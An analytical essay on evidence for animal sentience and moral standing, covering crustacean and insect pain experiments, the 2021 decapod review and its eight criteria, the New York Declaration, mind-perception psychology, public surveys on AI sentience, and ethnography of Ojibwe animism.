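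This inference is easiest with animals whose brains resemble ours. Other mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that scientists link most closely to human experience. Birds have a different structure with similar connections, and fish have nothing much like it. The ancestors of crabs separated from ours over 500 million years ago, so the case for feeling in crabs has to rest largely on what they do. That separation doesn't show that crabs feel nothing, since octopuses can see with eyes built differently from ours.

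A reflex protects an animal immediately. If pain also evolved, it presumably brought a further benefit that made the extra circuits worthwhile. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of experiments on crustaceans, therefore recommends predicting how pain should change an animal's behaviour and then testing those predictions.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

A hermit crab lives in the empty shell of another animal and prefers some kinds of shell to others. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. A simple reflex would drive a crab out however good the shell was. If the crab instead weighs the shock against the value of the shell, it should be more reluctant to leave one it prefers.

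At 8 volts, 8 of the 22 crabs in the less preferred shells moved out (36%), compared with 4 of the 33 in the preferred shells (12%). No unshocked crab left its shell. When the researchers later offered a new shell to the shocked crabs that had stayed, they were more likely to take it than crabs that had not been shocked, and they spent less time inspecting it first. In a companion study, *Motivational trade-offs and potential pain experience in hermit crabs*, researchers raised the voltage gradually. Crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the others at 15.0.

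The statistical results are less convincing than the experiment's design. If the type of shell made no difference, chance would produce results like those at 8 volts a little less than one time in twenty, which only just meets the usual standard. The companion study met that standard only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction, and it would have failed the more common two-way test.

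The two kinds of shell also differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed more closely against the crabs in the poorer shells and given them a stronger shock. But a stronger shock should have made the crabs react sooner as well as leave sooner, and in the companion study their first visible reaction did not depend on the type of shell.

Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, avoided the problem by changing the smell of the water instead of the shell. Crabs that smelled a predator were less likely to leave their shells when shocked, as we would expect if they were weighing one danger against another. But a strong smell of mussels, which are potential food, had the same effect. Birch and colleagues conclude that we can have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make such trade-offs.

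They also warn that a very simple mechanism can produce behaviour that looks like a trade-off. Hungry nematode worms tolerate more danger than well-fed ones, but hunger may just make them worse at detecting the threat, in which case they aren't weighing food against danger.

### Crickets with a hot antenna

*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports that when researchers touched a bee's antenna with a probe heated to 65°C, the bee groomed that antenna more than the other one over the next two minutes. People used to say that insects never tend their injuries, but according to the paper, nobody had tested this.

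A 2026 study repeated the idea with house crickets, the insects that people farm most. Its researchers describe it in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. They tested 40 males and 40 females, and each cricket experienced a hot probe, an unheated probe and no contact, in random order. The people who scored the ten-minute films didn't know which treatment they were watching. Touching an antenna with the hot probe more than doubled the chance that the cricket would groom that antenna, and roughly quadrupled the time it spent grooming. The grooming tapered off over several minutes. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports that it made no difference whether conditions were more or less stressful.

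This is stronger than the hermit crab evidence, partly because hopeful observers could not influence the scores. But similar results have not always held up in other species. One group found that prawns rubbed an antenna after researchers put acid on it, but another group later saw no such rubbing in two kinds of shrimp and a crayfish.

Directed grooming also calls for caution as evidence of pain, because nineteenth-century physiologists found that a frog without a brain would still wipe acid off its skin with the nearest foot. The cricket study shows that a cricket's nervous system registers where the harm is and responds to it for minutes, but not that the cricket feels pain in its antenna. The case for pain depends on combining the grooming with other findings, such as that crickets have nociceptors and respond less to injury after morphine.

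### The eight criteria

Combining findings was the purpose of the British review of 2021. Birch and colleagues revised an earlier list, from 1991, that they thought too easy to satisfy. It gave credit, for example, to an animal that kept responding after an injury, but even jellyfish become more sensitive after a harmful event, and they have no central nervous system. The new list has eight criteria, and the reviewers rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each one:

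| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives | Lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Has nerve pathways linking the two | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals alter its response to harm | High | Very high | Low | Very high |
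| 5. Trades off harm against reward | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| 6. Protects the injured part flexibly | Very high | Very high | High | Low |
| 7. Learns to associate harm with other things, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low | Medium |
| 8. Seeks out painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| **Overall evidence of sentience** | **Very strong** | **Strong** | **Substantial** | **Substantial** |

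The overall grade depends on how many criteria are rated high or very high. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence, five or six as strong, and three or four as substantial. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, while sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

The fourth criterion is hard to test because a drug may just make an animal sluggish. The best crustacean evidence comes from a 2014 study of crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. After electric shocks, the crayfish avoided the light arms, but they explored them again when given a drug that relieves anxiety in people. A drug that only slowed them down is unlikely to have had this effect.

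The eighth criterion is the most persuasive by itself. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some of them with acid and confined them to the one they preferred. These octopuses came to avoid that chamber. When she relieved the stinging with a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer that one, and a reflex can't explain that preference. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid showed neither change.

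The grades measure how much good evidence there is, not how likely an animal is to feel pain. A "low" rating in the table nearly always means that few people have looked. Octopuses and true crabs have interested scientists for decades, but hardly anyone has studied farmed penaeid shrimps, which meet only one criterion. Schnell et al. found the same pattern in an update on octopuses and their relatives. Nautiluses met one of eight criteria, but the researchers were not confident that any group had failed any criterion. So the animals that people already found interesting have the best evidence, which gives some support to the philosophers who say that attention has to come before proof.

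Counting criteria also gives having nociceptors as much weight as seeking out painkillers, although an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors. The reviewers acknowledge this and call their scheme a rule of thumb. They still recommended that British welfare law cover all decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, because the law already protects every vertebrate on the basis of research on a few species such as the rat. This demand for consistency is fair, and Parliament acted on the recommendation in 2022.

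### What the New York Declaration asserts

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (New York University, 2024) states that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. Andrews, Birch and Sebo launched the declaration in April 2024, and more than 500 researchers have since signed it, according to Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*.

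The signatories did not declare that insects are conscious, though the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) suggests they did. They put no number on "realistic possibility" and recommended no policy. They also did not claim that a bee's experiences, if it has any, matter as much as a person's, which is a moral claim that no experiment could establish.

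### The sceptics

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objected to the declaration in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter. The declaration is about experience, such as how pain feels, but the evidence for it is about flexible behaviour, such as learning and problem-solving. Lau argues that such behaviour can occur without experience. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats. If a person can do this without visual experience, perhaps a fish can too. Lau also questions how widely scientists agree, since some, such as Joseph LeDoux, doubt that researchers have shown consciousness even in rodents.

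Blindsight shows that some impressive behaviour is a bad marker of awareness, but it also suggests how to find better markers. Researchers can look for tasks that people manage only when they are aware of what they are responding to. Grooming a hot antenna isn't a test of this kind, but Birch and colleagues already make some use of the idea. People seem to form simple associations unconsciously, whereas learning to connect two events with a gap between them is more closely linked to awareness, so an animal that can do it gives better evidence.

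Lau's objection is stronger against "strong scientific support" than against "a realistic possibility". To undermine the weaker claim, he would have to show that experience in fish or crabs is a remote possibility, and blindsight doesn't show that. He also worries that statements about fish have made fish research harder to fund. That may be a good reason to word declarations carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether fish feel.

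The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the declaration rests on a confused idea of consciousness inherited from Descartes. He thinks that animals obviously have sensations, that people have always known this, and that it calls for humane treatment without any declaration. This is believable about dogs but less helpful with crickets, since many people who have thought about the question sincerely doubt that crickets feel anything.

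### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews's 2024 paper "All Animals Are Conscious" makes a more radical proposal. It suggests that researchers should start by assuming that all animals are conscious and study how they are conscious instead of which ones are. According to Quaid's summary in *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (2025), part of her case is that existing theories take human consciousness as their only example and so exclude most animals that are only distantly related to us. She is also dissatisfied with markers. They turn up even in nematode worms, which have a few hundred neurons and are presumed by many scientists to feel nothing. Anyone who relies on markers must then accept that the worms are conscious or keep revising the list until it leaves them out.

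Laboratories have good reason to study simple animals without waiting until it is established that they are conscious. If consciousness has simple forms, scientists will find them sooner this way.

The assumption that all animals are conscious works less well as a guide to action than as a starting point for research. A sponge is an animal with no neurons, yet the assumption counts it as conscious, just like a dog. It is also hard to see what could overturn the assumption. Neuroscience News lists Andrews among those who think that we can conclude nothing from an animal's lack of markers. In that case, no experiment on sponges could count against their being conscious until we have a reliable theory of consciousness, which the assumption was supposed to help us find.

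### A threshold or a proportionate response

Farmers and cooks have to decide how to treat animals before the theory is settled. Sebo argues that we should give at least some consideration to every being with a "non-negligible" chance of being sentient, and give priority to those with a higher chance. In a 2023 paper on AI, he and Robert Long suggested one in a thousand as a possible threshold. Sebo describes two ways to proceed with a being above the threshold. We could treat it as fully sentient, to be safe, or multiply the chance that it is sentient by the amount of feeling it would have if it were.

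Birch prefers to classify animals as "sentience candidates" rather than use probabilities. He explains the term in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), and *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* applies it to crabs and their relatives. An animal is a candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to identify what might harm it and design precautions. In his view, we should then take precautions in proportion to the risk. He thinks experts should assess the evidence, while ordinary citizens should discuss which precautions are proportionate, because that is a question about values.

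The rules may give different answers about nematodes. Sebo gives them a low but non-zero chance of being sentient. If that chance is above one in a thousand, they count under his rule, and there are so many of them that they might count for a great deal. Under Birch's rule, we would also have to know what is bad for a nematode and what could be done about it, which would be hard to say at present.

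### Stunning crabs: a worked example

Suppose a factory boils 100,000 crabs a year. These figures are all invented. A crab that feels pain suffers for two minutes in the water, and an electric stunner would prevent 80% of that suffering. (Birch and colleagues report that stunning reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water but does not completely stop it.) The stunner costs £10,000 a year, or 10p a crab.

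If crabs feel pain, the stunner prevents 100,000 × 2 × 0.8 = 160,000 minutes of suffering a year. If they don't, it prevents none. To get the expected benefit, we multiply 160,000 by the probability that crabs feel pain:

| Probability that crabs feel pain | Expected minutes prevented | Cost per expected minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80,000 | 12.5p |
| 10% | 16,000 | 62.5p |
| 1% | 1,600 | £6.25 |
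| 0.1% | 160 | £62.50 |

With a threshold of one in a thousand, crabs count in every row, but that isn't enough to decide whether the factory should buy the stunner. If the owner treats crabs as fully sentient to be safe, the cost is 6.25p per minute of agony spared, whatever the probability that they are sentient. If she goes by expected value, she also has to decide how much sparing a crab a minute of agony is worth, which she can't learn from experiments on crabs. At £1, she should buy the stunner if the probability is above 6.25%, but at 10p it would have to be above 62.5%.

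Under Birch's rule, she would ask whether 10p a crab is a proportionate price for avoiding a serious risk of boiling animals while they can feel it. Most people would probably say yes. The answer changes for a fisherman who kills 500 crabs a year and would have to pay £3,000 for a small stunner, or £6 a crab. He could instead learn to kill each crab quickly with a spike, one of the methods Birch and colleagues consider most reasonable. Birch's rule would favour the spike, as would an expected-value calculation that included it as an option.

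The two approaches differ more when the numbers are huge and the probability is small. According to the title of the Down To Earth article, 370 billion crickets are farmed each year. If crickets had only a 1% chance of feeling pain, maximising expected value would mean treating their suffering as seriously as that of 3.7 billion crickets that certainly felt it. Someone who follows Birch could ask for a quicker method of slaughter without accepting that calculation, but she would have to admit that her judgement of what is proportionate might give too little weight to very large numbers.

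### Behaviour learned from human text

A marker is weaker evidence in a language model than in an animal, because the model has learned from vast amounts of writing by people who avoid pain and describe it. In a 2024 experiment by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, several models played a game in which the option with the most points also carried a stated penalty of pain, and some gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Hermit crabs make a similar trade-off between keeping a good shell and avoiding a shock, but they have not learned from human descriptions of pain. The models would probably make the same choices whether or not they felt anything. For this reason, some researchers look at how a system works instead of at its output. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2026) derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and propose checking AI systems for them.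 Imitation is less likely to mislead us under this approach, but the results can be no more reliable than the theories, which scientists still dispute and which they developed mainly by studying people.

### From a marker to a claim

Tests of this kind can settle some factual disputes. They have shown that crickets and bumblebees do tend a harmed antenna, and they can show which way of killing a crab quiets its nervous system fastest. Accumulated results can also make it unreasonable to be confident that an animal feels nothing, as has happened with octopuses. But they can't rule out that an animal responds in all these ways without feeling anything.

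Even a perfect test for pain would not show that a crab has moral standing. Carruthers could accept the result and still say that crabs have no part in the agreement from which moral rules come. Birch and colleagues recognise that a separate step is needed, and state early in their review that a sentient being has interests and that it is wrong to give those interests inadequate consideration. None of the 300 studies could have established this moral claim.

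Failing the tests wouldn't show that a being lacks moral standing either. The eight criteria are almost entirely about pain, so Chalmers's Vulcans, who think and see but never suffer, would fail them. An oak would fail too, though it has moral standing if Taylor is right.

The tests matter most to a cook who already agrees that boiling crabs alive is unacceptable if they feel pain. Once she learns that true crabs meet five of the eight criteria, she no longer has a good reason to dismiss their scrabbling in the pot as only a reflex.

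## Experiments and surveys on whom people see as having a mind

Evidence that an animal has a mind can lead people to care about how it is treated. A cook may stop boiling true crabs alive, for example, after learning that they meet five of the eight criteria. How people treat an animal can also affect what they believe about its mind. A diner who has just ordered crab may find it convenient to believe that crabs feel nothing, and a child who has rescued one from a bucket may start to see fear in its movements. Psychologists have looked for both effects. They call attributing mental capacities to others "mind perception", whether or not the others have those capacities.

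This research can show whether our beliefs about animals' minds depend on things unrelated to the animals, such as what we are about to eat, but it cannot show which animals have minds.

### Feeling and planning

Much of this work builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a short study by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). In the study, 2,040 people completed 2,399 online surveys comparing 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, which was more capable of making plans, or which the respondent would find it more painful to harm.

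The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found that the 18 capacities formed two groups. They called one group "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. Respondents thought God had a great deal of agency but little experience.

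Experience and agency correlated with different moral judgements. Reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.85 with its experience but only 0.26 with its agency, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The judgement that a character deserved punishment for causing a death had a correlation of 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency. So people seem to link being a moral patient with feeling, and being a moral agent with planning and self-control.

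These correlations are less secure than the number of surveys suggests. They compare only 13 characters, so one or two unusual ones, such as God, could shift them considerably. The question about harm also asked how painful respondents would find it to harm a character, not whether doing so would be wrong. A farmer may find it very painful to shoot his old dog and still think he ought to. The descriptions weren't neutral either. According to the supplement by Gray and colleagues, respondents read that the dog, Charlie, was "a beloved member of the Graham family", whereas the frog's description was impersonal. Some of the reluctance to hurt Charlie may have come from concern for the family.

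The division also doesn't show which part of an inner life people care about. Consciousness belonged almost equally to both groups, so we can't infer from the study how respondents would have judged Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel good or bad.

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue from a series of experiments that people's ordinary judgements about moral standing depend independently on experience and agency. They think this explains why philosophers divide into two traditions, one that stresses pain and pleasure, which would include Singer, and one that stresses complex thought, which would include Kant. If they are right, a theory of moral standing that uses only experience or only agency will seem incomplete to many people.

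Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, defend the simpler view that people tie moral rights to perceived experience and moral responsibility to perceived agency. Their disagreement with Sytsma and Machery may be partly about the word "agency". Sytsma and Machery use it for the complexity of a being's thought and way of life, while the 2007 survey's version includes knowing right from wrong. An elephant's life is complex, but hardly anyone would hold an elephant responsible for a death. People may give elephants extra consideration for the first kind of agency but not for the second.

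*The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* describes a recent study that looked beyond the usual Western samples, with 1,255 participants in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave a being was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. This favours experience over agency, though agency may still play a smaller role. The participants all came from one online platform, so they may differ from people in the same countries who rarely use the internet.

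We would expect a strong relation between perceived sentience and moral standing if people first judge what a creature feels and then decide how much it matters, but also if they already care about some creatures and credit those with richer feelings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change either perceived sentience or moral standing and see whether the other changes too.

### Sharks, strangers and beautiful valleys

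In four studies reported in *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people gave less moral standing to animals they thought had a harmful disposition, and that this effect was independent of how intelligent or capable of suffering the animals seemed. People can therefore have unequal concern for two animals that seem equally sensitive and clever. The third study showed that the disposition itself mattered, not the animal's ability to act on it.

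The fourth study found that the effect mainly reflects concern for human welfare, which makes it easy to understand but hard to defend as a view about moral standing. A shark that attacks swimmers gives us a reason to stay out of the water, and perhaps to kill it, but a hook hurts a dangerous shark as much as a harmless one. We may think human attackers lose part of their claim on others when they could have chosen to behave differently, but a shark can't make that choice.

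Caviola and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with over 4,600 participants, who judged whether it was permissible to harm a few individuals to save a larger number. Participants were more willing to accept this when all the individuals were animals than when they were all humans, partly because they thought animals suffered less and had simpler minds. But the difference persisted even when the researchers described the animals as better able to suffer and think than some of the humans.

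It also persisted when participants felt more socially connected to the animals than to the humans. This is some evidence against the idea that the relational view describes how people ordinarily decide who matters, although a relationalist could say that belonging to the same species is itself a relation.

People also report moral concern where they presumably see no mind. PsyPost's *People perceive humans, animals, and landscapes that are beautiful* describes research by Christoph Klebl and his colleagues in which beautiful people, animals and landscapes got higher ratings of moral standing than ugly ones. The study suggested that this was because beautiful things seem purer. A beautiful valley doesn't feel any more than an ugly one does, so mind perception can't explain the gap. But participants who say a beautiful valley has moral standing may only mean that somebody ought to protect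 it, as they might say of a painting.

Many people accept that animals feel and still eat them. Discover's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?* reports on interviews in several societies, in which people of all ages were broadly willing to say that animals have mental lives but drew a sharp line between human and animal thought. Neldner, one of the researchers, suggests that this line helps people justify using animals for food, medicine or entertainment. If so, a person can agree with Bentham that animals suffer but avoid his conclusion by asking instead whether they can reason.

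### Beef, apples and the minds of cows

The best-known experiments on the opposite influence are about meat. Most people like animals and also like eating them, a conflict that the psychologist Steve Loughnan and his colleagues called the "meat paradox". People can ease the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals such as cows don't feel very much.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef had only an indirect effect, through another of the study's measures, on how much suffering they thought a cow capable of. The experiment is therefore better evidence that eating meat affects concern than that it affects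 mind perception. Since everyone ate one snack or the other, we also can't tell whether the beef lowered concern or the nuts raised it.

In the first of three studies in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2011), 71 psychology students in Australia rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities and said whether they would eat them. The researchers left out eight vegetarians. The more mind the remaining students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80).

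The causation could run in either direction. The students may avoid eating dolphins because dolphins seem clever, or they may think little about the minds of prawns because they eat them.

The second study tried to change how people thought of an animal's use. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep on grass and read that it would move to other paddocks and spend its time grazing. They rated how much it had each of 15 capacities, from pain and hunger to planning and pride, on a scale from 1 to 7. After five minutes on an unrelated task, they saw the other animal, also on grass, and read that it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On average, they rated the grazing animal 4.30 and the one bound for the abattoir 4.08.

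Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with a much larger and older sample of 959 American meat eaters. They published their plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. The correlation between mind and edibility was almost the same, at −0.45. The effect of reading about the abattoir was a little smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 62 people in 100 rated the animal bound for the abattoir lower.

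The effect on ratings is therefore probably real, but the explanation is less certain. In the original study the abattoir always came second, and Jacobs and colleagues kept this order. Participants might give lower ratings the second time because they are bored or because they interpret the questions more strictly.

The third original study helps with this, because everyone in it rated two animals. It began with 128 students, who each rated a cow or a sheep. Later they learned that they would write about where meat comes from and then taste some food. Eight dropped out because they didn't want to eat meat. The experimenter put a bowl of apples on the table next to a plate of roast beef or lamb. The remaining 120 students all wrote the essay with the food in view, but half of them expected to taste the meat and the other half an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the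 second animal, the one whose meat they had just written about.

| What the students expected to eat | First animal | Second animal |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |

The ratings of the students who expected apples hardly changed, so neither repeating the task nor thinking about how a cow becomes beef seems to lower ratings by itself. Both groups did those things, but only one was about to eat beef. This is the strongest evidence that self-interest changes how much mind people see, but Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment. It involved 120 students at one university, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the groups' second ratings about one time in thirty.

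The changes are also small. The students who expected meat lowered their rating by 0.28 on a seven-point scale, which is too little to suggest that they had come to see cows as the mindless machines Descartes described. Because the researchers averaged the ratings for all the capacities, which in this study included reasoning and imagining, we can't tell whether the students doubted that the cow could feel pain or only that it could plan.

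Bastian and colleagues explain the results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. They propose that students deny the cow a mind because it makes them feel better about eating it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. The students who expected meat were in a slightly worse mood than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who lowered their ratings more did report fewer bad feelings, though the correlation was only −0.19. Bastian and colleagues say they wouldn't expect an overall difference in mood, because the students had a chance to deny the cow's mind before anyone asked how they felt. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on the weak correlation, which might have another explanation: students who felt untroubled for some other reason might also have thought less about the cow.

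Other findings raise doubts about the details. Jacobs and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Possidónio and others that found no link between how edible people thought animals were and how well they thought the animals could think or feel. *The 'me' in meat* tested the idea that people disengage from the ethics of meat to protect their good opinion of themselves. If so, people who had just reminded themselves of their good qualities should have less need to disengage. The researchers found no evidence that this exercise changed beliefs about animal minds. Perhaps the exercise was too weak, or people have a simpler motive, such as not wanting to spoil a meal.

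### Corpses and robots as victims

In the meat experiments, people who expected to benefit from an animal's death saw less mind in it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found that harm can have the opposite effect. In four experiments, participants who learned that somebody had deliberately harmed a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse attributed more mind to the victim than participants who hadn't learned of any harm.

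Ward summed this up in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, saying, "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." According to Swiderska and Kuester, the three had proposed that people understand a wrong as something one mind does to another, so when they see a deliberate wrongdoer and no obvious victim, they attribute a mind to whatever was harmed. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) later tested this with pictures and short descriptions of robots, and again people saw more mind in a robot that somebody had harmed.

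Ward's slogan is true only of the minds that people attribute. If a vandal stabs a corpse, onlookers may come to feel that somebody is suffering, but the corpse feels nothing. Crary holds that we need an ethical orientation before we can recognise a mind at all, and these experiments support her in so far as the moral response comes before the attribution. But the moral response also led people to see minds that weren't there, though this is less clear for the vegetative patient, since some patients who can't respond may be aware.

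Ward, Olsen and Wegner knew that their result seemed to conflict with earlier research on dehumanisation, in which people see victims as less than human. In a fifth experiment the victims were conscious, and participants attributed less mind to them when they were harmed. So harm seems to make people attribute more mind to a victim they see as having little, but less to one they see as having plenty.

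This would explain why people attribute less of a mind to the cow and more to the robot, but the two sets of experiments also differ in another way. The students who expected roast beef were going to take part in what happened to the cow, whereas people who read about a tormented robot had done nothing to it. The fifth experiment suggests that self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because its participants were also only observers.

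This theory is hard to apply to a crab. After watching a boy pull a crab's legs off, someone who thinks of crabs as little machines might see more feeling in it, while someone who already believed that crabs feel pain might see less. Until we can use the theory to predict where the turning point lies, either result would seem to confirm it.

Other experiments have asked people to imagine an animal's point of view, which is closer to what philosophers such as Weston and Plumwood recommend. Among humans, taking another's perspective can improve relations between groups. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* reports two experiments in which participants took the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial being, with no overall effect on their moral attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a short imaginative exercise will change how people think of pigs, but much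 weaker evidence about the effect of longer contact, such as looking after a pig for a year.

### How many people think AI systems feel

Survey results on artificial intelligence vary widely depending on how the question is asked. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it could have them, and people who used it more often gave it higher ratings.

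In the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey of a nationally representative sample of American adults, only about one in five said in 2023 that some existing AI system was sentient. Colombatto and Fleming's two thirds would also include someone who thinks there is just a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something, which makes the gap less surprising. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that between 2021 and 2023 people came to attribute more mind to AI, feel more moral concern for it, and see it as more of a threat. Chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023, so today's proportions may be quite different.

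A joint rise in mind attribution and concern doesn't show that one caused the other, since news about chatbots could have increased both. It is also unclear how much of the concern is for the machines' own sake. In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported banning it. People might support a ban to prevent the creation of beings that suffer, or because they are afraid of sentient AI.

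A 2025 survey distinguishes more clearly between attributing experience to AI and being concerned for its welfare. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues questioned 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. The median member of the public put the chance that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024 at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. More people favoured than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems that have subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

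The question assumed that the machines had feelings, so doubts about that shouldn't explain this result. People were also more willing to protect the environment than the machines, though almost everyone thinks most of the environment feels nothing. Respondents may have been thinking of how clean rivers benefit humans, in which case they weren't comparing moral standing. They may also have found it hard to accept the assumption that a machine could feel.

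Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment by Ladak and colleagues on which features of a machine make people care about it. The 1,163 participants judged descriptions of artificial beings, and the features that stood out were having a body, helping others, making decisions independently and expressing emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi say that this supports their framework, because people reasoned from relational and behavioural cues instead of verified consciousness. But people also worry about a limping dog without verifying that it is conscious. Expressing emotion is one of the main signs by which we judge that a person or an animal feels something, so participants who gave weight to it may have been trying to work out whether the artificial being could feel. Helping others is better evidence for Pasandi and Pasandi's reading because, like the harmfulness that Piazza and colleagues studied, it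 isn't an obvious sign of being able to feel.

### What a rating can tell us

Nearly all this evidence consists of ratings on a scale, and it isn't always clear what people mean by them. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that we can think of a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that a real mind may need a brain. A driver whose car often won't start might rate it 3 out of 7 for stubbornness without believing that it is stubborn. Some of the mind that people attribute to a kicked robot may be figurative in the same way. Researchers could check this by asking participants to bet on their answers or to give up something for the victim's sake.

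Most of the studies also describe a situation to participants instead of putting them in it. Reading that a cow is going to an abattoir is different from having to look at the cow, as a slaughterman does. Bastian and colleagues suspect that workers in such jobs come to see animals as relatively mindless all the time, but their studies of students can't show this. The third meat study is closer to a real situation than most because the students expected to eat the beef on the table.

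Participants can also guess what the researchers want. In the second meat study, each participant read the paddock and abattoir descriptions within a few minutes of each other, and some may have noticed that only the animal's fate had changed. Nobody in the third study correctly guessed its purpose.

Even if every result held up, the results alone would not establish what people owe to animals. Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, say that finding the psychological causes of people's preference for humans can't settle whether the preference is right. But they think it could contribute to the debate, because people on both sides may agree that some of those causes are morally irrelevant. Hunger seems to be one. A cow's capacity to suffer doesn't depend on whether someone wants to eat beef, so a person who estimates that capacity to be lower when she is hungry should trust the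 lower estimate less.

The same reasoning applies to someone whose estimate of a robot's feelings rises after a stranger has kicked it. Finding the influence does not show what the correct answer is in either case. A cook who suspects that her menu is affecting her opinion of crabs might ask what she thinks about hermit crabs, which behave similarly but which she has never wanted to eat. If she is readier to believe that hermit crabs have feelings, she has a reason to recheck the evidence on the crabs she cooks, which the reviewers rated as stronger than the evidence on hermit crabs.

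## Field studies of societies that treat animals and places as persons

In the meat experiments, students who expected to eat beef saw slightly less mind in a cow. The Yukaghirs, a small indigenous people of north-eastern Siberia, live mainly on elk (moose in North America). Their hunters spend much of the year trying to kill elk, yet they consider the elk a highly moral animal and treat it as a person.

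Anthropologists use the word "animism" for outlooks in which animals, plants, places or things can have souls or be persons. If recognising other beings comes before ethics, studying communities with such an outlook should show what kind of ethics follows. The evidence comes mostly from ethnography, in which a researcher lives among people for a long time and describes what they do and say. Her hosts may know far more about bears than she does, but she can learn only what they think they owe to a bear, not whether the bear really has a claim on anyone.

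### Are all the stones alive?

*Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (Hallowell, 1960) describes the outlook of Ojibwe people on the Berens River in Canada. They used the word "grandfather" both for old men and for powerful beings such as the Thunder Birds. Hallowell called these beings "other-than-human persons", a phrase that many anthropologists have since adopted. The Ojibwe also counted the sun, the winds and the "masters" who control each species of animal as persons of this kind.

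Ojibwe grammar puts stones in the same class of nouns as people and animals, so Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are." He had seen a big stone roll around a ceremonial tent, following his father. Another man, John Duck, bent down to a boulder that a trader had dug up and asked it whether it had ever been in his ceremonial pavilion. He reported that it hadn't. Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe have no doctrine that stones are alive, but leave the possibility open and go by experience.

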